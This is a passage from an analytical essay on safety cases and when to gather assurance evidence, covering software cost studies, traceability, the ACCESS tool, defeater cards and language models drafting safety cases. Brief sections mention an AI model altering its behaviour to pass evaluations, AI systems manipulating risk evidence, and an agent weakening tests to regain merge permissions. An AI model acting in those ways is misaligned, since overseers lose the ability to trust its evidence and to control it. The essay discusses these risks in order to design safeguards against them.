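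Greenblatt raises the main objection himself. Evidence will be thin, and companies can avoid looking for bad news. A company might then conclude in its risk report that there is no compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like permission to go ahead, whereas a failed safety case sounds like a reason to stop. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but expects that "an emphasis on safety cases just results in developers making bad safety cases". He would let a company include a safety case in its risk report for others to criticise.

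These are predictions about how people in AI companies will behave, and Greenblatt does not compare companies that use the two kinds of document. The predictions are plausible, given what happened with the Nimrod, but they do not support postponing the work. Greenblatt wants companies to start practising with risk reports immediately, and he considers the argument less important than the evidence. A team that collects evidence without claims in mind may also repeat the mistake of the braking trials, where nobody recorded the details that the safety case would need. Greenblatt accepts that someone has to interpret the evidence at least enough to decide what matters.

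Feakins and colleagues think his criticism applies to safety cases that developers write at the end to confirm what they have already decided. They reply that developers preparing a proper safety case gather evidence about risk throughout development. This answers his complaint that safety cases distract from evidence. It does less to address the pressure on a company that intends to release the model regardless of the argument, since that pressure may exist from the first day.

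Anthropic has since moved towards risk reports. On 10 February 2026, it described a rule requiring it to write an "affirmative case" once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The case had to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explain how the company had reduced them. Two weeks later, Anthropic published a complete rewrite of the policy, which introduced regular Risk Reports. These go further than Greenblatt's minimum, because Anthropic has to assess the overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits of training or deploying its models justify it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the reports as valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

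### Harmless in tests or safely designed

Feakins and colleagues object that a system's harmless behavior in final tests does not show that it was designed safely. They argue that in much of the work on AI safety cases, developers call a system safe because they cannot find anything wrong with it at deployment. Aircraft, they point out, are safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm, and the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the argument. This criticism fits Clymer and colleagues better than Buhl and colleagues, who advise building the case gradually. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that advice but find it too brief.

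The comparison is right about the limits of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an aviation requirement that a failure should not be expected in the entire life of all aircraft of one type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, the total is 60 million hours, and a 3,000-hour test programme covers one part in 20,000. AI developers have a similar problem. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, 1,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. At a million tasks a day, it would happen about 100 times a day. The developer would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use.

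Aviation also shows why the early steps matter. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. System failures arose because the requirements did not cover all the hazards. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not addressed the danger of a fault in a single sensor that fed the flight-control software. Verifying the software against its requirements would not have revealed the problem.

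Aircraft engineers can predict much of what a design decision will do. They can calculate how much load a thicker wing spar will bear, then test the spar to check. An AI developer that removes documents about dangerous chemicals from the training data cannot calculate what the model will still be able to work out. Bloomfield and Rushby say that learned systems are hard to specify and verify because people lack detailed knowledge of how they work. Careful decisions during training are therefore weaker evidence of safety than careful decisions about a wing, and the final tests matter more.

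Those tests may not be reliable enough to justify the extra reliance on them. Buhl and colleagues warn that a model might change its behaviour to pass an evaluation, and suggest that safety cases may increasingly need evidence from inside the model or from the training process. The developer has to record evidence about the training process during training. Some design choices also affect what anyone can check later. Feakins and colleagues want managers to consider, before developing a new kind of model, whether it will trade visible reasoning for better performance. If the model does not write its reasoning in readable words, a monitor will not be able to read it at release, however careful the developer is at that stage.

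### Whether future AI could clear the debt

Another argument for waiting is that future AI systems will do the work. A stronger model might design better tests, examine another model's internal workings and draft the safety case much faster. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2023 OpenAI statement as an example of a developer planning to have AI "solve" AI safety. They consider the plan questionable unless decision-makers also come to understand the results.

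On this argument, assurance debt shrinks over time. If closing a gap would take 100 days of work now but only 10 in a year's time, with AI help, then waiting saves 90 days, and it endangers no one while the model sits unused in storage. But if the model is in use and the gap carries a 1% chance of serious harm each month, the chance over the year is about 11%. Wallich and Douglas reply that harm in the meantime cannot be undone, although a quick and excellent audit next year may prevent further injuries.

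Waiting may not even save work. A future system could repeat tests on a stored copy of today's model, but it could not recover training records nobody kept or reasons nobody wrote down. The work may also grow faster than the ability to do it. If AI makes testing 10 times as fast, but the next model's additional abilities and uses require 20 times as many tests, testing will take twice as long as it does now.

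The developer would also need reason to trust the AI system that did the work. The deference arguments of Clymer and colleagues require an AI adviser to be at least as reliable as human experts and to consistently give its best judgement. The developer must first show this with a trustworthiness argument, and Clymer and colleagues think some of the main arguments of this kind will probably require fundamental research advances. In its policy, Anthropic also warns that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, analysts must consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. A developer that plans to leave its assurance debt to a future model must therefore show that the model is trustworthy before the handover, using evidence that does not depend on the model's own claims.

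## Whether postponed assurance costs more

Many safety engineers think it unwise for a developer to leave its safety case until release, because the work may have become much harder by then. Hall and Rapanotti, in *Assurance-driven design in Problem Oriented Engineering*, warn of both costly redesigns and over-engineering. The warehouse company, for example, might buy brakes twice as strong as the robot needs because nobody has worked out what deceleration the safety case will require.

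The chemical plant at Sellafield that needed three designs fits this account, but it is only one example. Estimating how much delay usually adds to the cost requires measurements from many projects. The best measurements are of software errors, which are only partly comparable to gaps in a safety case.

### Measurements from software projects

Software engineers have believed since the 1970s that an error becomes far more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a system. Barry Boehm's 1981 textbook *Software Engineering Economics* drew on projects at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies, and showed the cost in large projects rising about 100-fold before delivery. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) looked for the evidence behind this belief and found only nine sources that used data from real projects. Much of the original data is no longer available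 to check. A 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine estimates of the effect, but four came from fictitious examples and only one from real project data.

Menzies and colleagues then tested the belief on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The projects were mostly small, with a median of 6 people and 61 days. They included banking systems and web applications, as well as 19 aviation projects and 15 for medical devices. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method in which developers log their working time to the minute and record when they introduced and removed each error. The table gives the times for two kinds of error.

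| When the team removed the error | Requirements error: median | One in ten took longer than | Coding error: median | One in ten took longer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review soon after the work | 13 minutes | 42 minutes | 10 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Test of a single unit | 10 minutes | 40 minutes | 12 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Test of units together | 33 minutes | 95 minutes | 14 minutes | 58 minutes |
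| Test of the whole system | 24 minutes | 126 minutes | 13 minutes | 47 minutes |

None of the increases was close to 100-fold. The only statistically significant one was for errors made in planning, which took a median of 8 minutes to remove in a requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing.

Menzies and colleagues found hardly any rise in the time needed to remove coding errors later in development. This result is convincing because their method should have exaggerated any rise. They divided all the time a team spent on a review or test by the number of errors it removed, so a slow test that found few errors gave a high time per error.

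The figures for requirements errors are less clear. Their median time roughly doubled by the system test, and the slowest tenth took three times as long. The times varied so much that the statistical tests could not distinguish this increase from chance, but a real doubling might produce the same result. Menzies and colleagues were also looking for a very large effect, which they defined as a time in one phase greater than the times in all the earlier phases combined. By that definition, a requirements error found in the system test would have to take more than 100 minutes. The hypothetical interest on the robot's braking trials, which grew from 10 days to 15, would fall far short of that threshold, but a company would still want to avoid it.

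The teams also did a lot of early checking and removed 44% of their errors before they wrote any code. The errors that survived until the system test may have differed from the ones that reviewers caught, since nobody chose at random which to leave in. The data stop at delivery, and fixing an error after that may mean recalling a product. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM have reported that errors in large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early in development, but they did not publish their data.

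An older case, closer to safety work, is a missile defence system with a million lines of safety-critical code, where the cost of fixes rose only slowly during coding and testing. Boehm credited a process that focused on removing architectural risks early. If Boehm was right, late changes were cheap there partly because the team had done the most important work first.

### From software errors to safety evidence

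These results apply best to gaps that a team can close by editing text or rerunning an automatic test. Adding an assumption that somebody forgot to write down last month takes a few minutes if they still remember it, and so does rerunning a test on a stored copy of the software.

The study's findings carry over badly to the robot's braking trials, where delay makes evidence harder to get because the rig is taken apart, the wheels are changed and the engineer who designed the trials leaves. At the end of a 61-day software project, the code is still on the same computers and most of the team is probably still there. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when the means of getting assurance evidence disappear. It also counts only errors that somebody found, so it leaves out hazards that nobody listed, however much harm they do later.

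Menzies and colleagues accept that the effect may persist in high-assurance software and complex architectures, but say they have no evidence either way. Their aviation and medical projects cannot settle the question, because the times varied too much for a reliable answer when the researchers split the data into smaller groups.

Delay can also save money. Pedersen Notander, Host and Runeson interviewed engineers at four companies in four industries and found that the cost of certification is related to how often the product changes. A team that gathers its evidence early may have to gather it again after each change. Suppose the robot company runs its 10 days of braking trials early, and three later changes each force it to repeat half of them. The trials then take 25 days, compared with 15 for a single late set on a rebuilt rig. With only one such change, both plans take 15 days. The interview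 finding is qualitative and comes from four companies, so it cannot show which of these situations is more common.

### What practitioners report

In *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018), seven of nine interviewees said that a team should start its safety case early and update it as the software develops. One safety analyst described doing this successfully for an aerospace system, from the concept through to the test reports. The study invited 45 people, and the nine who agreed to take part included developers, safety analysts, researchers and two assessors from a US federal agency, with 6 to 25 years of experience.

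The interviews also revealed a drawback of starting early. Participants rated managing change as the second most important difficulty with safety cases, after the size of large ones. A change to the software can require a change to the safety case, and participants knew of no effective way to keep the two consistent, so a team that starts early has this problem for longer.

Cheng and colleagues took care over their analysis. Two researchers sorted the answers into themes, a third applied the same themes independently, and they dropped any theme on which agreement was poor. This shows that the researchers interpreted the answers consistently, but the participants could still be wrong about costs, which nobody measured. The invitations went to personal contacts and attendees of software safety events, so enthusiasts for safety cases were probably overrepresented. Cheng and colleagues also say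 that practitioners rarely integrate the safety case early in real projects, which suggests that some of the advice rests on little experience of following it.

In a survey of 31 practitioners by Osama Doss and Tim Kelly, half said that the first hazard analysis did not always find safety problems early. In *Integration of Software Safety Assurance Principles with an Agile Development Method*, Doss (2016) examined what safety professionals thought of agile methods, in which teams build software in short cycles. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser report that 87% of the participants had worked on safety-critical systems and 77% had practical experience of agile methods. The participants strongly supported repeating the hazard analysis and the work on the safety case throughout development.

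This result supports starting early only if the team keeps repeating the analysis, because a single analysis at the start will miss hazards. It doesn't support waiting until the end, since the participants wanted more rounds of analysis. But "not always" is a weak claim, which a participant could agree with after seeing one missed hazard in a 20-year career. Even if the 31 participants had been a random sample, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. Their extensive agile experience may also have inclined them to favour repeated analysis.

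BlackBerry QNX has published something closer to a before-and-after comparison. The company prepared six safety cases for its operating system between 2010 and 2016, all of which satisfied the auditors. In 2018 it used eliminative argumentation for the same product and found more than twenty problems that it had missed in the earlier cases. It could fix some immediately. For others, it sent the certification body 13 formal requests, in each one admitting a departure from a standard and setting out a plan to correct it.

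One problem concerned code reviews. Programmers had to publish the results of an automatic check whenever they submitted a change for review. When the safety team asked whether they did this, they said yes, and a spot check confirmed this. When the team instead asked whether anyone could think of a time when they had not, some programmers said they did not always repeat the check after a reviewer asked for corrections. They had worried about this for some time but had not thought it serious enough to report.

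This is good evidence that the way a team asks about its doubts affects what it finds, but poor evidence about timing, because the product already existed in both cases. A safety case can evidently pass six audits with problems still in it, but BlackBerry QNX does not say how long each problem had been there or what it would have cost to fix sooner. A seventh examination by any new method might also have found something. The company says the new approach saved significant work by replacing two parallel safety cases with one, but does not say how many hours.

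### Where aircraft accidents begin

Late assurance could also be worse without costing more, if a team finishes its safety case on budget but misses a fatal hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that modern aircraft accidents have come from hazards that the safety requirements did not cover, and that none has come from faulty verification of the finished system. In the Boeing 737 MAX, a fault in a single sensor could cause software to push the nose down even though the software followed its specification.

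If this pattern is general, a project should be more reluctant to postpone hazard analysis than verification. A late braking trial can still reveal a weak brake, even if the timing is inconvenient. But if nobody has identified wet floors as a hazard, the project won't plan a braking trial on them at all.

Aircraft engineers already start hazard analysis early and return to it as the design develops, so the pattern does not show that delay caused the missed hazards. As Bloomfield and Rushby say, the accidents are evidence that hazard analysis is hard. They add that wider organisational failures may also contribute.

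Aviation verifies its software mainly through code reviews, automatic analysis and testing, which Bloomfield and Rushby call slow and expensive. This work may be why no accidents have resulted from faulty verification, so the record does not show that verification matters less. An industry that cut back on verification could not count on the same record.

In *Combining Requirements Engineering and Program Analysis to Build System Safety Arguments*, Seater and Jackson instead attribute most system failures to wrong assumptions about the system's surroundings. In these failures, they think, the requirements are correct and the components meet their specifications, but the specifications are not enough to meet the requirements. The robot could fail in this way. The requirement that it stop before touching anyone is correct, and its brakes might meet a specification written for dry concrete,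 but the dock floor is wet.

The disagreement is partly about labels, since Bloomfield and Rushby would probably count the wet floor as a failure to describe the environment or to properly check the safety requirements. A project deciding what to postpone can draw similar advice from both accounts. At the design stage, it takes a minute to write down that the brakes are designed for a dry floor, and someone who works in the dock can then object.

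### How little anyone has tested safety cases

Evidence on timing is thin partly because evidence on safety cases in general is thin. Habli and colleagues reviewed it in 2021 and found little serious research into whether safety cases improve safety more than other uses of the same money and effort. The main earlier evaluation, which Rinehart and colleagues wrote for NASA in 2017, relied on published literature and on what practitioners said about their own work. Habli and colleagues judged accounts of large projects that used safety cases to be little more than detailed anecdotes.

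This criticism comes from researchers at the University of York, where much of the theory of safety cases originated, so hostility to the method does not explain it. Habli and colleagues point out that most safety activities lack this kind of evidence, because accidents are rare, companies keep their safety cases confidential, and no manager wants to pay for the same assurance work twice. They do not conclude that safety cases fail. But credible alternatives exist, such as detailed technical standards for each industry, and a company choosing between these and safety cases has little evidence to guide it.

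A proposed study of aircraft software would compare three approaches: a safety case with an explicit argument, a detailed hazard log, and the documents that an aviation software standard already requires. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to find out whether each approach improved the engineers' understanding of how software failures lead to hazards. They would then count safety events caused by software over five years of operation.

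Habli and colleagues expect the benefit of a more rigorous argument to depend on the system. It might add very little for an ordinary wheel-braking system, which engineers already understand well, but prevent accidents in software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. How much assurance can be postponed could also depend on the system. A company building its tenth similar robot can probably leave more of the safety case until late than a company building its first, because it already knows most of what the case will contain.

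They also want researchers to find out first what safety engineers actually do, so as not to test remedies for problems those engineers may not have. Some of this work has begun. In 2024, Osborne and three colleagues published a comparison of safety engineering as people want it, as the rules require it and as it happens in practice.

### A study that could settle the cost question

Comparing companies that start assurance early with companies that start late would give only weak evidence about whether postponing it costs more. The early starters may have better engineers, more money or stricter regulators, and any of these could explain a better result.

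A fairer study would vary the timing within each project. Several companies would list the gaps in their safety cases at the design stage and exclude any that could endanger someone while open. They would then randomly choose which of the remaining gaps to close immediately and which to leave until just before release. Gaps that need the same test rig would have to be assigned to the same group, because a rig left in place after an early test would artificially lower the cost of later tests.

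For every gap, the company would record the days spent on preparation, testing, repeats after a change, and any redesign that the results made necessary. If a gap disappeared because the company dropped a feature, it would stay in the count with the days already spent on it, which might be 10 if the team had closed it early and zero if it had waited. Leaving such gaps out would hide the main way that delay saves work. Reviewers who did not know when each piece of evidence was produced would judge how well it supported its claim, to test whether late evidence is also worse.

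Suppose that costs vary about as widely as the repair times that Menzies and colleagues recorded. The study would then have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the typical cost with only about 75 gaps that still needed closing at release. It would need about 220 to have the same chance of detecting a 50% rise, like the one in the robot's braking trials.

Rare but lengthy redesigns would be harder to measure. If one postponed gap in 20 led to a redesign, a study with 37 postponed gaps would have a 15% chance of including no redesigns, and researchers might conclude that postponement added little work. Yet a single 60-day redesign could take more time than postponing all the other gaps saved. Researchers would need to combine results from many companies or supplement the trial with detailed case studies of the redesigns that did occur.

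Drawing lots for individual gaps would also not show whether a team should write the whole argument early, since the same project cannot be run both with and without an early argument. Testing rival explanations against the same case, as Habli and colleagues recommend, is more practical here. If early arguments save money by improving designs, project records should contain design changes that began with a doubt in the safety case and were made before the company ordered parts. If early arguments merely shift the work to an earlier stage, projects that wrote the argument late should have made the same design changes at the same stage, and projects that wrote it early should have spent many hours updating it.

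## Whether evidence gathered during engineering stays valid

Starting a safety case early saves little if the team has to repeat tests after every change to the product. In the earlier comparison, the robot's early braking trials grew from 10 days to 25 because three changes each invalidated half the results, while a single late set took 15 days. If each change had invalidated only a tenth of the results, the early trials would have taken 13 days. The two plans take the same time when each change invalidates a sixth of the results.

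The team has little control over how much evidence a change invalidates, but it can keep records that show which results the change affects. Without such records, it has to either regenerate all the evidence or guess which results are still valid.

### Collecting evidence during normal work

Many of the tests that engineers run every day for their own purposes could support a safety case if the team connected them to its claims. To do this, the team links each claim to a requirement, the requirement to the parts and code that meet it, and those to the tests that check them. The robot's stopping claim, for example, is linked to the requirement that it slow at 1.25 metres per second squared or more, then to the brakes, the wheels and the speed setting, and then to the braking trials. An engineer can trace a claim to its evidence, or a brake part to every claim that relies on it.

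With each result, the team records the software version, part numbers, load, floor type, speed and date, and keeps the raw measurements. A test script can read the software version and speed setting from the robot, which is more reliable than having an engineer type them in, but someone still has to enter the floor type by hand.

Software tests can run automatically whenever a programmer proposes a change. With such a test, the programmer could have learned within minutes that the earlier edit to a settings file made the robot too fast for its braking claim. The test would use the new speed and the deceleration from the latest trials to calculate the combined distance the robot and a walking person would travel before the robot stopped, and it would fail if that distance was more than 4 metres.

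A script can't carry out physical trials, such as driving a loaded robot across wet concrete, so these have to happen less often. The company might run the calculation for every change, a few braking tests each month, and the full trials before a release.

### New brake pads

Suppose the supplier stops making the robot's brake pads and offers a replacement that grips harder. When the purchasing engineer enters the new part number, the links produce a list of every result the team obtained with the old pads.

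| Evidence | Link to the pads | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner detection trials | None | Keeps the results |
| Analysis of the software that holds the robot still | None | Keeps the results |
| Braking trials on dry and wet concrete | Direct | Repeats them |
| Measurements of how fast the pads wear | Direct | Repeats them, and checks the new pads every day until it has the results |
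| Time the brakes take to engage | Possible, because the new pads are slightly thicker | Repeats a ten-minute bench test |
| Trials showing that the load stays in place | Indirect, through the deceleration | Waits for the new braking figures |

The new pads slow the robot at 1.9 metres per second squared on dry concrete. The robot and the walker now cover about 2.5 metres instead of 3, so the stopping claim is safer. An engineer who considered only stopping would have approved the pads. But the load trials only went up to a deceleration of 1.6, and nobody knows whether a crate stays on the robot at 1.9, so the change has removed the support for the claim that the load stays in place.

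The links can also be incomplete. If the new pads shed more dust and it settles on the scanner's window near the floor, the scanner may no longer detect people at 4 metres. Nobody had thought of dust, so nobody linked the pads to the scanner, and the scanner trials stay listed as valid evidence. A mechanic who cleans the robots might notice the problem long before anyone reading the safety case does.

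This change invalidates nearly all the braking results, far more than a sixth, whereas a new version of the delivery-scheduling software might invalidate none. Before it runs any trials, the company can use the links to find which results depend on parts it expects to change. If the supplier has warned that the pads are going out of production, a short trial with the old pads is enough for now, and the full trials should wait for the replacement.

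### When a claim loses its support

Detecting stale evidence protects people only if the team acts on it. Software teams already block a merge (adding a change to the shared version of the code) when an automatic test fails. They can also block any change that leaves a safety claim without current evidence, until somebody restores the evidence or narrows the claim. For claims that depend on physical trials, it makes more sense to block the release. Programmers can then keep working with the new pads in the parts list, but no robot leaves the factory with them.

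A rule that blocks any change that fails a test depends on reliable tests. Suppose that 200 tests run on every change, and that each has a 0.1% chance of failing for a reason unrelated to the change, such as a slow server. About 18% of harmless changes would fail at least one test. Programmers who lose an hour to a false alarm every week will soon ask for a way to bypass the rule.

The usual remedy for false alarms is to rerun a failed test and accept a pass the second time. This nearly eliminates them, but it also hides faults that appear only occasionally. A fault that makes a test fail in one run out of ten would get past the tests 99% of the time instead of 90%. For tests that support a safety claim, the team should therefore record the first failure and have someone explain it, even if the second run passes.

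### ACCESS and the underwater vehicle

In *ACCESS*, Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) present the most complete method of this kind, built around a safety case that engineers update throughout development. They demonstrated it on an underwater robot that does maintenance in an enclosed pond, where it could hit obstacles or splash nearby workers. In their software tool, an engineer links each piece of evidence to its source engineering file and attaches a small program that checks whether the file still supports the claim. When the engineer runs an evaluation, the tool opens all the files, runs the checks and marks an error on any part of the safety case that fails.

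One check uses a spreadsheet of component failures in a sensor's power supply to test whether at least 90% of the failures in safety-related components are either harmless to the safety goal or caught by a protective mechanism. At the rates Wei and colleagues list, these components fail 129 times per billion hours in total, and 8.5 of those failures would be dangerous and uncaught, which gives a score of 93.4%. If an engineer switched to memory whose error correction catches 90% of faults instead of 99%, the dangerous uncaught failures would rise to 17.5 and the score would fall to 86.4%, so the next evaluation would show an error. The check cannot detect whether the original 99% figure was wrong.

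Wei and colleagues also timed three similarly experienced engineers as they developed two subsystems and the safety cases for them. One worked by hand, another used general modelling software, and the third used the ACCESS tool.

| Work | By hand | General modelling software | ACCESS tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply, steps 1 to 5 | 505 minutes | 185 minutes | 83 minutes |
| Steps 4 and 5 alone (modelling behaviour, building and verifying) | 380 minutes | 99 minutes | 4 minutes |
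| Power supply, all seven steps | Not possible | 262 minutes | 87 minutes |
| Navigation unit | 1,143 minutes (steps 1 to 5) | 502 minutes | 105 minutes |

The last two steps make the safety case respond to data from the working system, which a text document cannot do. The manual process therefore covers less work, so the totals understate the savings. But each condition had only one engineer, so a quick or careless engineer could account for much of the difference. The engineers with modelling software also worked faster on the navigation unit because they reused languages they had created for the power supply.

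A bigger weakness is that Wei and colleagues measured time but not the quality of the arguments. Almost all of the time saved comes from steps 4 and 5, which took 380 minutes by hand and 4 with the tool. Some of the 380 minutes must have gone on finding documents and copying numbers, and losing that work does no harm. The rest may have gone on reading the evidence and considering whether it was good enough.

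The method also depends on machine-readable engineering files. The tool evaluated a set of 5,689 model elements in about 4 seconds, but ran out of memory on a far larger artificial set. The checks for live data ran every 50 milliseconds, but on simulated readings because the vehicle was not ready for operational trials. They tested whether readings fell within a plausible range, such as 50 metres either side for the distance to an obstacle, so a sensor stuck at 12 metres would pass.

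### Recording doubts and confidence

A failed check shows that something in a file has changed, but not why anyone was worried about it, which the next engineer needs to know to decide what to do. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose in *Defeater Cards* a one-page form for each defeater, meaning a specific reason to doubt the safety case. They drew up 16 criteria for recording a doubt well, based on 46 papers and their own experience, and grouped the card's fields under what, why, who, when, where and how.

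Several of the card's fields concern change. They record the card's version and date, the event that would make the doubt a real problem, the component and conditions the doubt applies to, and the risk that remains after any remedy. In the drone example, the safety case assumes that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable. The card records that glare or partial cloud can make the sensors disagree, and the drone then alternates between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. This happened in 15 of 100 test missions. The remedy, which stops the camera from pointing too near the sun, is not available on every airframe, and the doubt is still open.

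The robot company could write a debt card for the doubt "unless somebody changes the pads", with any new pad part number triggering a review. Wallich and Douglas's debt cards have a review date, but the supplier might change the pads the day after a review, so a trigger is useful as well. Somebody still has to connect the trigger to the parts list, or the new pads will be fitted without anyone reviewing the card.

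Gohar and colleagues applied the cards to the drone and to a device made of DNA, and published 12 more cards from seven systems. They found that many defeaters in the literature amounted to "Unless it doesn't work", and that filling in a card forced them to think about how it might not work. They have not yet studied other people using the cards, and they warn that a team could fill in cards for trivial doubts and leave out the serious ones.

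The example also shows how fragile links are. The paper's text attaches the drone's card to claim G1.2, but the card lists the claim as C3.2 and words it slightly differently. *ACCESS* has a similar mismatch between its text, which describes a check of transitions t4, t5 and t6, and its printed code, which looks up t4, t6 and t7. These may only be misprints, but in a working project the first would leave the doubt attached to the wrong claim, and the second could produce a reassuring result about the wrong part of the design.

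Even with correct links, someone has to judge how much confidence remains after a change. Diemert's doctoral dissertation, *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2026), presents Certus, a method for safety cases that use live data. Engineers express their belief in vague but meaningful terms, such as "very high belief", because a figure like 93% would suggest more precision than they have. Certus then uses a small formal language to work out how belief in the lower claims, and any defeaters, affects belief in the top one. A belief can also depend on whether some evidence is available or on the current value of a performance measure.

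For example, the robot team could state that its belief in the stopping claim is very high while it has braking trials for the current pads, and low otherwise. The new part number would immediately lower that belief, and the effect would spread up to the top claim without a meeting. Diemert evaluated the method by analysing properties such as stability and sensitivity, and through one case study. These evaluations can show that the language behaves consistently, but not that "very high" was the right judgement or that teams who use Certus make better decisions.

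### AI agents that change the software

Keeping evidence current gets harder when AI agents write much of the code, because changes arrive faster than people can review them. In *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development*, a position paper from the telecoms company Ericsson, Britto (2026) identifies six gaps between current methods and what such a project would need, one of which is validity under continuous change. For every change, the team should be able to tell which claims, assumptions, models and tests are affected, what it can reuse and what it must produce again. Without this, Britto argues, faster coding only creates a queue of work waiting for assurance.

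Another gap concerns what agents may do given the current assurance. Britto would tie an agent's permissions to the state of the evidence. An agent might be free to explore and prepare a change but not to merge it. With stronger evidence, it might be allowed to merge, but a person would still have to approve the release. If the evidence became invalid, the agent's "authority should contract automatically". In the robot project, an agent could keep editing the navigation software after the pads changed, but could not merge anything that relied on the old stopping distance.

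This is a sensible extension of the rule about blocked merges, but if passing tests restore the agent's permissions and the agent can edit the tests, it can regain those permissions by weakening a test. The company would have to keep the tests, the links and the permission rules where the agent cannot change them.

Britto describes the design as a hypothesis and has not built or tested any of it. The proposed evaluation would make changes of different risk to the same system and measure how often the design gives false assurance, how long it takes to restore assurance after a change, and how often it interrupts people unnecessarily. The other gaps are about deciding whether a specification is clear enough to hand over, planning and producing evidence quickly enough, and judging whether to believe that evidence.

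When the product is an AI model, links narrow the work much less. A brake pad affects a few other parts of a robot, but further training can alter any of a model's behaviour, so every result from the old version becomes doubtful. A developer can rerun automatic tests overnight, but trials in which human experts probe the model take weeks, so there is a good case for saving most of these for a version that is unlikely to change much. Evidence about the access controls around the model may stay valid because these are separate software, but evidence about how often a monitor catches the model misbehaving may not, since the new version may misbehave differently.

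Evidence can also stop applying when the model stays the same but its use changes. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) describes a ledger that ties each result to a particular deployment, set of tests and range of situations. Evidence from one deployment never counts towards another. This rule would be wasteful for the robot, because brakes work the same way on similar concrete in two warehouses. It is easier to defend for an AI agent, because people may not know which differences between two deployments matter.

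### Language models that draft and review safety cases

Language models might reduce the work of keeping a safety case current by writing and checking its text. The recent trials are small, and many use models well behind the best available in late 2026.

Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, used a fairly small model to draft 70 assurance cases about cybersecurity requirements in European law. The model repeatedly searched the technical documents for a wildfire detector. Of the 356 pieces of evidence in these cases, 307 cited a document. Ikhwantri and colleagues state that this measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct. They treat the other 49 as signs of gaps in the documents, which would be useful to find before an audit, but the model could also have missed a document or invented the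 evidence.

They then trained a second model to judge whether a statement supports a claim, and tested it on an independent auditor's records. It was right 88% of the time, but the test had only 24 pairs of statements, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. The product's owner, who co-wrote the paper, separately reviewed a sample of judgements and agreed with only 42% of those from this version. The owner could also answer "unsure", and the samples may have differed, so the two figures do not necessarily conflict, but the gap is large enough that a company should not rely on the 88%. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) similarly concludes from other studies that models can generate the structure of a safety case but struggle with accuracy and traceable evidence without human review.

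Finding doubts may suit language models better, because a person can discard a bad suggestion. But people can disagree about which suggestions are bad. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, reanalysed 171 doubts that a model had generated about a car's cruise control and the Large Hadron Collider's protection system. Two safety experts had scored how well each doubt stated the flaw, its location and the reason it mattered. They gave the same score for the reason on 42 of 75 cruise-control doubts (56%). Chance would have produced about 57% agreement, given how often each expert used each score.

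Statisticians express this as Cohen's kappa, the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

(0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across the two systems and three kinds of score, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to assign the scores, using doubts on which the experts agreed, and it reached an average F1 score of 0.84 (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1). The program is more consistent than the experts, but consistency is easier on doubts that people already agree about. A high score for a doubt also means only that it is clear and specific, so the doubt may still be wrong.

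In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, write 960 reviews of four assurance cases. The models' ratings agreed about as often as expected by chance. Their suggestions were most useful on the rules of the notation and least useful on whether the argument expressed enough, partly because the models could not see the documents that the cases cited and reported those documents as problems. The models did not reliably find the claims marked as undeveloped, and sometimes found none. Those marks are the visible part of the assurance debt, and an ordinary program could list them all by searching the file.

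These results are a poor guide to what current models can do. A newer model with access to the documents would probably review a safety case much better. Someone would still need to check its conclusions, at least until a trial on complete safety cases shows how often it misses a serious fault.

### Evidence without reasoning

The main objection to this automation is that it produces plenty of evidence without much thought about whether the evidence supports the claim. Graydon and Lehman (2025) raise this objection in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, a set of slides from NASA's Langley Research Center. They found 14 works on using language models for assurance arguments, eight of which tested the idea, and concluded that none had shown that it worked. Some tests asked a model about notation whose rules are in online manuals. Others asked it to reproduce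 small examples from academic papers, which may have been in its training data.

Graydon and Lehman also describe the models as producing text without regard for truth, and expect them to struggle with unusual cases. That criticism is dated, since it concerns models much weaker than today's, but their point about people still holds. They argue that "the thinking is the hard part", so automating the typing saves little effort, and that supervising a machine's argument is a different task from writing one. Nobody knows how well engineers supervise such arguments, and a fluent draft may tempt them to skip the thinking.

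How much this matters depends on where the value of a safety case comes from. Bloomfield (2025) asks, in a set of slides titled *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, whether people produce good safety cases because they struggle or despite it. If struggling makes engineers notice, for example, that braking harder may throw the load off, a tool that removes the struggle also removes that benefit, however good the document looks. If the struggle is mostly with formatting and lost test reports, engineers are better off without it.

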